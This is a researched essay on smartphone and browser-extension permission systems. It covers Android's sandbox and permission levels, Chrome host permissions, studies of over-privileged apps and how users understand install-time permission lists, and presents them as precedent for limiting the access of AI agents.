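# Smartphone and browser-extension permissions as precedent for AI agent access

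## How phones and browsers limit what software can reach

A permission is a named right, such as reading the contact list or using the camera, that an operating system or web browser checks before it lets software use the resource. Phones apply permissions to apps, and browsers apply them to extensions, which are add-on programs that do things like block advertisements or fill in passwords. Au, Zhou and colleagues (2011) found some form of permission system on almost every smartphone platform in *A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models*, and noted that Google's Chrome browser and Facebook's app platform had them too. Makers of AI agents now have to set the same kind of limits, and they can draw on almost two decades of evidence from phones and browsers about how such limits work in ordinary use.

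### Why desktop programs could reach everything

A program on a traditional desktop computer runs under the account of whoever starts it and has all of that person's rights. A card game can read the person's tax returns. *Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda) traces this to the older security model, which was meant to isolate users from each other. That model treated other users as the threat and a program as acting for the person who ran it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authorizations. On a desktop, the principal was the person, and the program was not a separate one.

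That arrangement does not protect people from software they start themselves. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), Google's account of Android's design, gives ransomware as an example. A program that encrypts every file its user can reach breaks no rule of the operating system, because the user has the right to rewrite those files. The same is true of a program that copies login tokens from the browser or keys from a cryptocurrency wallet.

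Android, which Google released in 2008, made each app a principal, an entity with its own permissions. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* describes how Android reuses the separation Linux already kept between people who share a machine. Each app gets its own Linux user ID and runs in its own process, as if it were a different person logged in. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps the apps apart. If an app tries to read another app's data or dial the phone, the kernel blocks it because the first app's user ID lacks the right. This isolation is called the sandbox, and an attacker generally has to break the kernel to get out of it.

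An app that could reach nothing outside its sandbox would not be much use, so the system uses permissions to let it reach particular things. Permissions are based on the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the access its job requires. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) explains that traditional applications start with all of the user's privileges, while modern ones start with few and have to obtain the rest.

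Desktop systems have slowly been moving the same way. According to *Protecting user data with App Sandbox*, Apple requires a sandbox for apps distributed through its App Store and lets developers of existing Mac apps choose whether to adopt one. Windows is further behind. In *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026), Microsoft announced that Windows would ask users before an app uses files, the camera or the microphone, "just like on your smartphone". The company said it would introduce the change in phases but gave no dates. It also said it would expect more transparency from both apps and AI agents.

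### One request, from the manifest to the data

A messaging app that searches the phone's contacts for people the user knows must first declare the READ_CONTACTS permission in its manifest, the file that lists the permissions the app may use. The declaration does not grant access by itself; the user must also approve it. Before Android 6.0, users accepted the whole list of permissions when they installed an app. Since then, the app has had to request access to contacts while it is running, through a dialog that the operating system draws. Android records the grant against the app's user ID.

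The app must still query the Contacts Content Provider, a separate program that comes with the system, because it cannot open the contact list as a file. The query travels through Binder, Android's mechanism for calls between processes, which gives the receiving side the caller's user ID. Before any data is returned, code on that side checks with a trusted system process whether this ID holds READ_CONTACTS. If it does, the provider returns the names and numbers; otherwise the query usually fails with an error called a SecurityException, which crashes the app unless its developer wrote code to handle it.

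Android has to check permissions outside the app. Every Android app carries a library of functions for talking to the system, but the library runs inside the app's own process with the app's own rights. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) showed how a programmer can bypass the library and send requests directly to the system process. The Android Open Source Project's *Android permissions for system developers* states the general rule that no app code is trustworthy, so the receiver must do the checking. Felt and colleagues also found no central policy for these checks. Google's programmers had placed them one by one throughout the system code, so each function was protected only if someone had put the check in the right place.

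When a user installs an app that has declared the INTERNET permission, Android adds the app to a Linux group that is allowed to open network connections. The kernel enforces this rule directly, without going through a system service.

None of this controls what an app does with the contacts after reading them. READ_CONTACTS does not provide confinement, Saltzer and Schroeder's term for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. An app with internet access can upload the whole list, and current Android grants that access automatically at installation, so the person who approves the contacts request isn't asked separately where the contacts may go. In 2011, Au and colleagues listed among the known complaints about Android that some combinations of permissions were far more dangerous than the individual permissions, and that Android had no way to warn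 users about them.

### Android's permission levels

Android does not put every request to the user. Version 2.2, which Felt and colleagues took apart in their 2011 study, defined 134 permissions at three levels:

- Normal permissions cover actions that could annoy the user but do no harm, such as changing the wallpaper.
- Dangerous permissions cover actions that can cost money or expose private information, such as sending text messages or reading contacts.
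- Signature and system permissions cover the most powerful actions, such as deleting other apps or controlling backups. Android gave them only to software that carried the device maker's cryptographic signature or sat in a special system folder, and ignored requests from anyone else.

Android still classes permissions as normal or dangerous, but the consequences of each class have changed. According to Google's *Permissions on Android*, an app now receives normal permissions automatically at installation but must request each dangerous permission through a runtime prompt, which appears while the app is in use. Google has also added a more restricted class called special access, which includes reading every notification and installing other software. An app cannot show a prompt for special access, so the user has to find the right page in the settings and switch it on. Mayrhofer and colleagues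 describe the extra effort as deliberate.

Google sets each permission's level and therefore decides whether Android asks the user. It also decides how much one approval covers, which can be more than the dialog described. Google groups related permissions to limit the number of dialogs, and once a user has approved one permission in a group, Android grants the others on request without asking again.

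### How host permissions differ

A browser extension also has a manifest, and some of its entries resemble a phone app's, such as those declaring that it uses the browsing history or storage. The most important entries, host permissions, have no close equivalent on phones. A host permission lets an extension read and change pages on specified websites. The developer writes it as a pattern, which can match one site, every site under a domain or, with a special pattern that Google provides, every address on the web.

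An extension gets broad powers over any site that matches its host permissions. According to Mozilla's *host_permissions*, it can, among other things, insert scripts into the site's pages, observe the browser's requests to the site and, if it has also declared the cookies permission, read the cookies that keep the user logged in. Google's *Declare permissions* lists much the same powers for Chrome.

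A phone permission specifies a kind of data, so whoever approves READ_CONTACTS knows it concerns contacts, even if the app's purpose is unclear. A browser extension's host permission instead specifies a website and covers whatever is there, such as account balances at a bank, emails on a webmail site, or medical results in a patient portal. A script inserted into the page can read all of it and change what the user sees. If the permission uses a pattern that matches every site, one approval covers nearly everything a person does in the browser, including on sites they have not visited yet.

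Browsers do offer narrower permissions. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, the internal documentation of the open-source project behind Chrome, describes one called activeTab, which gives an extension access to a single tab until the user closes it or moves to another page. But browsers differ even in whether they tell users about host permissions at installation. Chrome lists them, Firefox has done so for extensions in the current manifest format only since version 127, and Safari does not.

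### Who decides, and when

Mayrhofer and colleagues describe Android's rule as multi-party consent, in which the developer, the user and the platform must all agree to an action. The developer agrees by writing the code and the manifest, the user by answering prompts or changing settings, and the platform by enforcing its own rules. A store can be a fourth party when its staff review apps before publication. Apple's early iPhone relied heavily on this review, but Android does not depend on it because people may install apps from anywhere.

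Every point at which a system can ask people for permission has a drawback, and Felt and colleagues compared several of these points in 2012. Approval at installation works for any permission, including those an app must use when the phone's owner is absent; their example is a security app that deletes the text messages on a stolen phone. But the list of permissions interrupts people who are trying to install an app, and it looks almost the same every time. A prompt at first use makes the permission's purpose easier to see but interrupts a task. Most systems then apply the answer to later requests by the same app, a rule known as ask on first use. Asking at every use gives people the most control, but it is also the quickest way to make them stop paying attention. People pay less attention to a prompt when they see it often, and this effect, called habituation, carries over to similar warnings.

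People can also withdraw a permission later in the settings, though the Android Open Source Project acknowledges that few do. When a new version of an extension needs more than the user has granted, Chromium disables the extension until the user accepts the addition. Chromium compares the warning texts rather than the permissions themselves, so a new permission that carries no warning goes through unnoticed. A permission that the extension once held, gave up and now requests again also goes through unnoticed.

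### The early platforms compared

Phone makers began with very different approaches to limiting what apps could reach. Au and colleagues rated six systems on how much control they gave users, how much information they conveyed and how much interaction they required. The last column of the table below, from the same survey, shows when the decision was made.

| System | First release | Permissions open to outside developers | Control | Information | Interaction | When the user decides |
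|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maemo (Nokia) | 2005 | 0 | None | None | None | Never |
| BlackBerry OS | 2006 | 24 | High | High | High | Whenever an app goes beyond the default set |
| iOS (Apple) | 2007 | 1 | Low | Low | Low | At first use of location |
| Android (Google) | 2008 | 75 | Medium | High | Low | At installation, for the whole list |
| WebOS (HP) | 2009 | 1 | Low | Low | Low | At first access to another app's media |
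| Windows Phone 7 (Microsoft) | 2010 | 15 | Medium | Medium | Low | Before installation, for the whole list; again at first use of location |

The researchers rated each design by their own judgment, without testing users, and some of the grades look generous. Android earns "high" for information because it had so many permissions to display, but Au and colleagues were unsure whether the detail helped people or confused them. Android also showed only what the developer had declared, which could differ from what the app did. BlackBerry's prompts appeared when an app attempted something, so they were better evidence of its behavior, but they constantly interrupted the user.

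BlackBerry's "high" rating for control deserves more skepticism. Its users could allow a permission permanently, refuse it permanently or grant it once, which was more choice than any rival offered. But developers generally assumed their apps would have every permission, and some apps malfunctioned after a single refusal. In practice the choice was often all or nothing, as it explicitly was on Android, where users could refuse a permission only by not installing the app.

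The low grades for iOS and WebOS reflect a different division of labour. Apple relied on manual inspection in its App Store and HP on a vetting process of its own, so their users had little to decide. The gap was still wide a year later, when Felt and colleagues counted 124 permissions in Android's installation warnings and two in iOS's prompts. (Counts for Android vary with the version and with what each study includes.)

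Au and colleagues saw the two newest systems, Android and Windows Phone 7, as a compromise between BlackBerry's frequent prompts and Maemo's lack of any. Asking for permissions at installation gave users some control and information with little effort. But developers had to declare in advance every permission an app might need, and they had little reason to keep the list short. Many apps ended up over-privileged, holding permissions they did not use.

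### AI agents, and three questions for the record

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define an AI agent as a system that combines a language model with other components to call and execute external tools. Each action, such as running a command or sending an email, is a tool call. Many agents also work inside a person's online accounts, where the user grants access by scope, a named portion of the account such as the calendar but not the mail. Michael and Roesner expect the old conflict between security and convenience to be sharper with agents, because an agent does not behave the same way every time, has an open-ended range of actions and cannot cleanly separate instructions from the data it reads.

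Three questions apply to each period from 2008 onwards: how much unneeded access software held, how well people decided when the decision was theirs, and what stopped working when someone cut the access. Researchers can measure unneeded access by comparing the permissions an app requests with the functions its code calls. *Towards Comprehensible and Effective Permission Systems*, Adrienne Porter Felt's 2012 dissertation, examined versions of the first two questions for Android and Chrome. It concluded that permissions were worth having but that the warnings failed to inform most users of the risks. The BlackBerry apps that malfunctioned after one refusal are an early case of the third problem, and users have little choice when refusing access means losing the app.

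## 2008–2012: apps and extensions asked for more than they used

In 2011 Felt and colleagues measured unneeded access with Stowaway, a program that analyzes compiled Android apps. Later measurements of apps and browser extensions use much the same method.

### How Stowaway measured unneeded permissions

The researchers first needed a table of which permission each Android function requires. Google's documentation covered only a few functions, so the team modified a copy of Android 2.2 to log every permission check. They then called Android's functions and read the log to see which checks each one triggered.

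Much of this testing was automatic. Randoop, a test generator, tries sequences of methods and passes the values they return to further methods. It got 60% of Android's 16,732 methods to run without an error. The team's own generator, whose tests a person could edit, raised that to 85%. To confirm the map's entries, the researchers ran the calls with and without the permission. The finished map contained 1,259 calls that need a permission.

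Stowaway then disassembles an app, collects the calls in its code and looks each one up in the map. The result is N, the set of permissions the app might need. If R is the set its manifest requests, the excess is R − N, the permissions in R that are not in N. An app with any excess permissions is over-privileged.

Take an invented recipe app that requests INTERNET, ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE, ACCESS_WIFI_STATE and CAMERA. Its code contains three relevant actions:

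| What the code does | Permission the map gives |
|---|---|
| Displays a web page inside the app | INTERNET |
| Checks whether the phone is online | ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE |
| Opens the phone's own camera app to photograph a dish | None |

The app needs INTERNET and ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE, but it also requests ACCESS_WIFI_STATE and CAMERA, which it doesn't need. Only an app that operates the camera itself needs CAMERA, so an app that just requests a picture from the phone's camera app can do without it.

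### One app in three

Felt and colleagues downloaded their apps in October 2010 from the Android Market, Google's store at the time. Most were popular free apps, and the rest were 100 paid apps and 100 recent additions. After setting some aside to train the tool, they analyzed 940 and found that about a third were over-privileged. More than half of the over-privileged apps had a single extra permission, and only 6% had more than four.

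The team checked 40 of the apps by hand. Stowaway had reported 42 unneeded permissions in 18 of them, and the team confirmed 39, in 17 apps, which gives an error rate of 7%. Among the 795 apps that Stowaway could analyze most completely, correcting for this error lowers the over-privileged share from 32.7% to 30.4%.

Felt and colleagues concluded that most developers were trying to request the right permissions and making mistakes, since developers who wanted as much access as possible would probably have requested more than one extra permission. The documentation was little help. It listed permission requirements for 78 methods, but testing found 1,259 methods that had them. Six of the 78 entries did not match what Android did. One named a permission that did not exist, ACCESS_COARSE_UPDATES, and five apps requested it.

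Many of the other mistakes were easy to make. Of the apps that requested CAMERA without needing it, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, as the recipe app does. Developers often requested ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE and ACCESS_WIFI_STATE together because the names sound alike. Some followed bad advice from message boards or forgot to remove a permission they had needed only for testing. *Curbing Android Permission Creep* (Vidas, Christin and Cranor, 2011) found that more than 4% of 34,000 free apps collected in March 2011 listed the same permission more than once, which has no benefit for the developer.

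Some developers also had a reason to over-request on purpose. Android did not update an app automatically if the new version requested more permissions, so a developer could avoid delaying future updates by requesting extra permissions from the start. Felt and colleagues mention this incentive but did not measure how many developers acted on it.

### What static analysis misses

Stowaway uses static analysis, examining an app's code without running it. This can overstate how many permissions go unused, because the tool misses some uses. Java programs can use a technique called reflection to choose which function to call while they are running, and 61% of the apps in the automated analysis used it. In 105 apps, Stowaway could not determine what some of these calls would do. It flagged 53% of those apps as over-privileged, well above the rate for the others. Felt and colleagues suspected that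 the difference came partly from false alarms and partly from developers making more mistakes in complicated apps.

Static analysis can also understate the excess. Stowaway counts a call as a use even if the call is in code the app never runs. When an app opens the contact list, Stowaway cannot determine whether the app will read it or change it, so it counts both permissions as needed. The researchers did not estimate how much excess they missed.

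### Browser extensions, with and without permissions

Firefox extensions in 2010 ran with all of the user's rights, so they could read or write any file and start other programs. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) analyzed 25 popular extensions and found that 88% needed less than this full access. However, 76% used functions more powerful than their task required, which made it difficult to reduce their access. The researchers designed a replacement based on least privilege, which Google adopted as Chrome's extension system.

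In *The Effectiveness of Application Permissions*, Felt, Greenwood and Wagner (2011) asked whether permission systems worked. Felt explained the reasoning in a seminar talk, *Do Static Permission Systems Work?* A permission list can warn people about malicious software, and it can limit the damage when an attacker exploits a bug in honest software. Both benefits depend on dangerous permissions being uncommon. If every app requests them, the warning doesn't help people tell malicious apps from honest ones, and the average bug remains serious.

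The project surveyed Android apps and Chrome extensions for dangerous and unneeded permissions. It also compared popularity with permissions and searched user comments for questions about permissions. The researchers classified a small set of Android apps by hand to identify over-privileged ones, but they could rely only on Google's incomplete documentation. Stowaway's map supplied the missing information a few months later.

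In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) tested how well permissions limit damage. They reviewed 100 extensions by hand, the 50 most popular and 50 chosen at random, for bugs that an outsider could exploit. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions. In 27 of those extensions, an attacker could take over the core, which holds the extension's permissions.

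An attacker who took over an extension would gain the permissions in its manifest. For 44% of the 27 extensions, that meant access to every website. For another 30%, it meant access to private data such as the browsing history, or to particular sites with sensitive information. The remaining quarter exposed little or nothing. Without a permission system, all 27 would have exposed everything the browser could do. An unneeded permission is therefore a risk even when the developer is honest, because whoever breaks into the extension gets it too.

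Carlini and colleagues had expected developers who were careless about security to be careless about permissions too, but the 27 extensions requested permissions at a slightly lower rate than the other 73, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 100 extensions, 31 had a vulnerability that the developer could have prevented by following one of two simple practices, such as loading data over an encrypted connection. The researchers argued that platforms should require safe practices, and their results helped persuade Google to do so for extensions that used new features from Chrome 18 onwards.

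### Requests grew, and popularity did not restrain them

Stowaway's first results describe apps at a single point in time. In *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, Wei, Gomez and colleagues (2012) tracked 1,703 versions of 237 popular apps, covering at least three years of each app. Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times. Changes to Android itself accounted for only 14 of the additions.

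Wei and colleagues also ran Stowaway on these versions and found that 25.2% of the apps were over-privileged throughout, 19.6% became over-privileged and 11.6% stopped being over-privileged. That implies the over-privileged share rose from about 37% to about 45%.

Stowaway itself may account for part of the rise. The NFC permission, which controls short-range radio, was among those most often added by apps that became over-privileged. Android introduced it after version 2.2, the version Stowaway's original map describes. If nobody had updated the map, Stowaway would have marked NFC as unneeded in every app that requested it.

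Apps that came with the phone were over-privileged more often, at 66%. They could also hold permissions unavailable to outside developers, and users usually could not uninstall them.

Developers had little to lose by requesting more permissions. *Is this App Safe?* (Chia, Yamamoto and Asokan, 2012) compared permissions with popularity and ratings for 1,860 Android apps, 5,943 Chrome extensions and 27,029 Facebook apps. Popular software requested more permissions on all three platforms. Ratings did not fall as the number of permissions rose; if anything, they were slightly higher. Chia and colleagues note that ratings typically reflect opinions of an app's features or performance, so they are a poor guide to privacy risk.

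Chia and colleagues did not analyze any code, and popular apps may request more permissions because they do more. That explanation is less convincing for the difference between free and paid apps. New free Android apps requested an average of 2.5 more permissions than new paid ones, and free apps still requested more after the researchers excluded six permissions that advertising code typically needs.

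### Three kinds of excess access

Stowaway can find permissions that an app never uses, but not permissions that cover more than the app needs. Vidas and colleagues give the example of an internet radio app that connects to a single address but has to request INTERNET, which opens the whole network. Because the app uses INTERNET, R − N is empty.

Access can also be excessive because an app uses it for something the user did not want. Vidas and colleagues show a battery monitor that requests the phone's location, among many other permissions. Their tool would accept the location request if the app's code reads the location, whatever the reason. Advertising is often the unwanted use. Wei and colleagues note that new versions of apps frequently requested the INTERNET and READ_PHONE_STATE permissions, which serve the advertising code that developers build into their apps.

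Unused permissions are the easiest to fix, because an app still works without them. Better documentation would prevent many of them. Vidas and colleagues built a tool that marks unused permissions as errors while the developer writes the app, and Wei and colleagues wanted app certification to include a similar check.

The radio app would stop working without the INTERNET permission. Only the platform can fix an overly broad permission, by offering a narrower one that developers must then choose to use. Chrome already let developers specify which websites an extension needed, yet 12 of the 27 extensions with vulnerable cores requested access to every site. Android went from 103 permissions in April 2009 to 165 in December 2011, but Wei and colleagues found only one possible case of Google splitting a permission into narrower ones. Most of the growth was in permissions that outside developers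 could not use.

A narrower permission would not stop the battery monitor from sending locations to advertisers, because location is the data they want. Someone has to judge whether the purpose is acceptable. A store can set rules about it, or users can decide for themselves if they know the purpose and can refuse without losing the app. Wei and colleagues mention another proposal, which was to give advertising code its own permissions, separate from the app's. In 2012 Android still had its all-or-nothing permission list, and Vidas and colleagues doubted that many users would pay attention to it.

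### Over-privilege after 2020

Later studies give no sign that over-privilege fell, although their methods differ too much from Stowaway's for a direct comparison. *NatiDroid* (2021) examined 9,475 apps from Google Play. About 96% of apps appeared over-privileged under two earlier permission maps, but those maps left out permission checks in the parts of Android written in C and C++. Some apps that played online media, for example, appeared not to need INTERNET. Adding the missing checks removed about 8,000 false alarms. The average app still had 3.5 or 6.0 unneeded permissions, depending on which earlier map the researchers combined with their own, so no single figure is very reliable.

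Apps do seem to have requested more permissions than they used. *NatiDroid* inspected 100 apps by hand and confirmed the result for 95. The other five still worked after the permissions in question were removed.

*Analysis of Longitudinal Changes in Privacy Behavior of Android Applications* (2021) found a similar gap for sensitive permissions. Apps declared three on average, but their code showed use of only one. Incomplete maps may explain some of the gap, because Google has not published its own. Recent versions of Android are even harder to study, and *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026), a research review, calls for better maps for Android 8 and later.

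Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, compared the manifests of 136,018 Chrome extensions downloaded in December 2019 with their code. They classed 59.2% as potentially over-privileged. A second download six months later produced no new findings. Of the 18,991 extensions that requested access to cookies, 12,174 had no code that used it.

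Developers still appear to request permissions they don't need partly because they are confused about what requires one. Chrome's tabs permission protects a few details, such as a tab's address and title, but extensions can use more than 80 related functions and events without it. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues suspect that many developers do not realize this.

The count largely leaves out host permissions, so an extension that requests access to every website and nothing else passes as compliant, even if it needs only one site.

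## 2011–2014: few people read the list shown at installation

Google did not review apps before they entered the Android Market, so users were mostly responsible for rejecting apps that requested too many permissions. They could do so at installation, when Android showed them the list of permissions. In 2011 two groups of researchers began testing whether people read that list and how they understood it.

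### One list, accepted or refused whole

The Android Market gave each app two pages. The first had a description, user reviews, screenshots and a download button. Pressing the button led to the second page, which listed the permissions. A large heading named the category, such as "Phone calls", and a smaller label named the permission, such as "read phone state and identity". Users had to tap a permission to see a fuller explanation. They could accept all the permissions or not install the app. *A Conundrum of Permissions* (Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues, 2012) reported that the permissions page had no cancel button, so people who changed their minds had to press the phone's back or home key. Anyone who double-tapped the download button accepted the permissions without reading them.

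According to Android's documentation, the list was meant to inform users of what their apps could do. Someone who saw that a wallpaper app requested permission to send text messages could decide not to install it, and if enough people did that, developers would have a reason to request fewer permissions. Google showed the list at installation because it expected that people who saw too many prompts during use would start approving all of them.

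### Notice, understand, act

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested this theory using Wogalter's Communication-Human Information Processing model, which comes from research on warnings. Under that model, a warning works only if a person, in turn, notices it, understands it, believes it, cares about the risk and acts. The researchers measured whether people noticed, understood and acted on the warnings. They did not study belief or motivation, because most people had already failed to notice or understand the warnings.

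The researchers ran two studies as a check on each other. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users in the United States and Canada, recruited through advertisements in Android apps. In October they met 25 users from the San Francisco Bay Area in a coffee shop and watched them install apps on their own phones. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention their interest in security until late in the interview, so that nobody would read the list just to please them.

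In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. The laboratory study measured this directly by having participants search for a coupon app and install it while thinking aloud. The researchers then asked what had been on the page participants had just passed. Of the 24 people in this part of the study, four (17%) had looked at the permissions. Ten had not looked but knew that the page listed them. The other ten (42%) did not know the list existed, and two of them had taken the page for legal terms of use. The close match between the studies is partly luck, since a sample of 24 is compatible with a true rate from 5% to 37%. Most participants (22 of 25) did consult user reviews before installing.

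The survey tested understanding by showing each respondent three of eleven permission warnings and asking what each one let an app do. Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, only eight (3%) got them all right. This is the study's best-known figure, but it understates how much people understood, because an answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. The average respondent got 21% of the questions right, and at that rate three right answers in a row would be rare. About half of all answers contained at least one correct option. On one question about reading text messages, none of the 54 respondents selected exactly the two correct options, messages sent and messages received, but only ten thought the permission let an app send messages.

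In the laboratory, participants read out the permissions of an app they had recently used and explained each one. On average, they got 39% right. The researchers then asked whether that app could send text messages without the owner's knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. One man who had done some Android development got it wrong because he did not know whether sending messages required a separate permission. To work out what an app can't do, a user has to know which permissions are missing from its list, and Android had more than 100.

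More than half of the survey respondents (57%) said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues suspected that this figure was too high, partly because the question came right after the quiz on permissions. When they asked for details in the laboratory, five people (20%) could give them. One had turned down a social networking app for fear that it would post their exact location. Another had avoided several apps after reading a newspaper article about what apps collect.

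Five of the 25 participants knew about the list and could explain at least 70% of their app's permissions, but only two of those five had ever cancelled an installation over permissions. One of the other participants who had cancelled could not describe any permission correctly.

### Neither a success nor a complete failure

Felt and colleagues concluded that the permission system did not help most users make good decisions, but that it did inform a minority, which might be enough if its members warned everyone else. Six of the 25 participants had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles. Earlier, a member of a web standards mailing list had called the system a joke because everyone clicked through. Felt (2012) replied that about 60% of people looked at permissions at least occasionally and about 20% had avoided an app because of them.

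Expert users showed little sign of protecting the rest. Android gave experts no way to check how an app used its permissions, and none of the five well-informed participants had any formal technical education. Chia and colleagues had found that apps with long permission lists were not rated lower, either.

### Technical labels and misleading headings

Kelley and colleagues interviewed 20 Android users in Pittsburgh and Seattle in the summer of 2011 and asked them to explain ten permissions as they would to a less technical friend. Most understood that "read contact data" meant their address book. For "read phone state and identity", most correctly guessed that the app could detect when they were on a call, but few realized that it also received the phone's unique ID. One participant thought "modify/delete SD card contents" meant that the memory card was nearly full. The permission to "act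 as an account authenticator" frightened people, and hardly anyone could say what it did.

Kelley and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from these interviews that people generally read the permissions screen. But they relied on what people said about their habits, and half of the participants never mentioned the screen until the interviewer did. The two studies' findings are compatible if many people had read the list at some time but few read it for any particular app.

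The category headings caused many of the errors that Felt and colleagues recorded. The permission to place calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many survey respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let an app make calls. Laboratory participants inferred from the heading "Phone calls" that an app could listen to their conversations or send text messages. Overestimating the danger is also a problem, because people who believe that every app can do alarming things have no reason to read the next app's list.

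Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings describe risks instead of resources, so that "full Internet access" might become "use your data plan". That wording would be easier to understand, but it omits the greater danger that the app could send personal data elsewhere.

Kelley and colleagues also found that participants mistakenly believed app stores tested apps and rejected harmful ones. Better wording would not correct this belief, and people who hold it have little reason to study even a clear list of permissions.

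### The list came after the choice

The permissions appeared only after the user had compared apps, picked one and pressed the download button. Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh (2013), in *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process*, tested whether showing the information earlier would give it more influence. They designed a checklist called Privacy Facts, which showed in plain terms which of eight types of information an app collected and whether it used advertising or analytics. They placed it on the app's first page, between the description and the reviews.

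After a laboratory trial with 20 people, they ran an online experiment with 366. In each of six categories, participants chose between two apps, one of which requested fewer permissions. One group saw Android's usual list after choosing, a second saw that list on the first page, and a third saw the checklist on the first page instead. Comparing the three groups separates the effect of timing from the effect of design. The table shows the share who chose the app with fewer permissions.

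| Category | Android's list, after choosing | Android's list, on the first page | Privacy Facts, on the first page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word game | 41% | 50% | 61% |
| Nutrition | 56% | 73% | 73% |
| Twitter app | 25% | 35% | 53% |
| Document scanning | 73% | 63% | 60% |
| Streaming music | 18% | 23% | 29% |
| Flight tracking | 41% | 37% | 35% |

Moving Android's list to the first page raised the share of people who chose the app with fewer permissions in four of the six categories, and the checklist raised it further in three of those. But in document scanning and flight tracking, people shown the checklist chose that app less often. The researchers had deliberately included a well-known brand in the music category and a difference in star ratings in flight tracking, and they concluded that brand and rating could cancel or outweigh the checklist's effect. That does not explain the result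 for document scanning, where the two apps had similar ratings and download numbers.

Participants chose between two apps side by side, which made differences in permissions easy to spot. In a separate experiment, Egelman (2012) found that people who cared less about price would consider privacy, but he warned that side-by-side comparison represents an idealized version of the Market. A later experiment, *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020), used a working app store with real apps and padlock icons for privacy risk. The icons shifted people's choices of photo apps, although the researchers could not rule out that familiar names had influenced them.

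Few people looked at Android's own permissions screen long enough to learn anything from it. Participants in the study by Kelley and colleagues spent an average of about 11 minutes making their selections but only 3.19 seconds viewing the screen, and four never looked at it.

### Warnings on nearly every app

Android showed permission warnings for about 90% of apps, so even people who started out careful could become habituated to them. Of the ten laboratory participants who knew about the list but ignored it, three told Felt and colleagues that they used to read it. Another participant said she had once worried about apps that requested her location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many apps requested it. Felt and colleagues suggested habituation as a likely explanation but did not claim to have shown it, since they met each person only once and could not observe attention declining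 over time.

Google had shown the list at installation to avoid this effect, but most people still dismissed it. Felt and colleagues recommended hiding permissions that carry no clear risk, such as connecting to a Bluetooth device, so that the remaining warnings would stand out. They also wanted to keep the category headings, despite the confusion, because a heading can combine several permissions into one warning. Better headings would have to be more precise without making the list longer.

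### The list gave no reasons

Even people who read and understood the whole list learned only what an app could access, not why. Lin, Amini and colleagues (2012), in *Expectation and Purpose*, studied how much the missing explanation mattered. In the 100 most popular Android apps, they identified 134 cases in which an app used the contact list, the phone's unique ID or one of two kinds of location. They then asked 179 Android users about these cases online. For each case, 20 people gave their judgment without being told why the app used the data, and another 20 did so after being told.

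People in the first group said whether they expected the access and how comfortable they were with it, on a scale from −2 to +2. Only 5% expected the Brightest Flashlight app to use their approximate location, and the average comfort rating for that access was −1.25. Across all cases, the share of people who expected the access correlated very closely with the average comfort rating (r = 0.91). The same people answered both questions one after the other, which may have strengthened the correlation.

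Participants were much worse at guessing why an app accessed particular data. Lin and colleagues determined the actual purposes by tracking where each app sent the data. When an app used precise location for its main function, 74% of participants guessed correctly. When it used the phone's ID only for advertising or market analysis, 22% guessed correctly and 58% had no idea. Participants were paid to read the description carefully, so ordinary Market users would probably do worse.

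Knowing the purpose made people more comfortable with all four kinds of access. Comfort with a dictionary app's use of approximate location rose from −0.83 to +0.80 once people learned that the app used it to show which words others nearby were looking up. But greater comfort does not always mean a better decision. If developers write the explanations themselves, they can make an intrusive request sound harmless, and Lin and colleagues acknowledged that some would lie.

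They therefore designed a screen that showed what percentage of users had not expected the app to access certain data, and what the app did with that data. In a test with five apps, people shown this screen identified what each app accessed more accurately than people shown Android's screen, and in most cases they spent less time reading. For a paper-tossing game called Toss It, 13 of 20 people who saw the new screen mentioned privacy when explaining whether they would recommend the app, compared with four of 20 who saw Android's. A Carnegie Mellon team later applied the same idea in its PrivacyGrade project, which graded about a million apps by the gap between what people expected and what the apps did, according to Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Gives Privacy Grade to Android Apps* (2014).

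### No way to refuse one permission

A participant in a study by Lin and colleagues learned that Pandora, a music app, could read the phone's contacts and asked, "Can I turn it off?" On Android in 2012, the only way to do that was to uninstall the app. People who wanted an app had little to gain from reading a list they could not change.

Felt and colleagues advised against letting people refuse permissions one at a time until people understood permissions better. Even their best-informed participants made mistakes, so the researchers expected individual choices to complicate the screen without giving people more control. Kelley and colleagues likewise doubted that people could make such choices without help.

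Both objections rest on how badly people explained the permission labels. Lin and colleagues asked an easier question, whether a particular app should be using a particular kind of data, and most people could answer it without knowing Android's terminology. The installation screen made even this question hard to answer because it appeared before the person had used the app.

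## 2012–2017: from asking at installation to asking during use

The iPhone already asked for location access during use. iOS showed a prompt when an app first tried to read the phone's location, and the user could refuse and still keep the app. Before iOS 6, location was the only data for which apps needed explicit consent, according to the security news site SC Media. Any app could read the whole address book without asking.

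### Path and the address book

In February 2012 a developer in Singapore found that Path, a social network for small circles of friends, had sent his entire iPhone address book to its servers, with names, email addresses and phone numbers. *Path uploads your entire iPhone address book to its servers* (Arun, 2012) describes how he was examining the app's traffic because he was thinking of building a Mac version. He could not remember giving permission, so he created a new account and tried again, with the same result.

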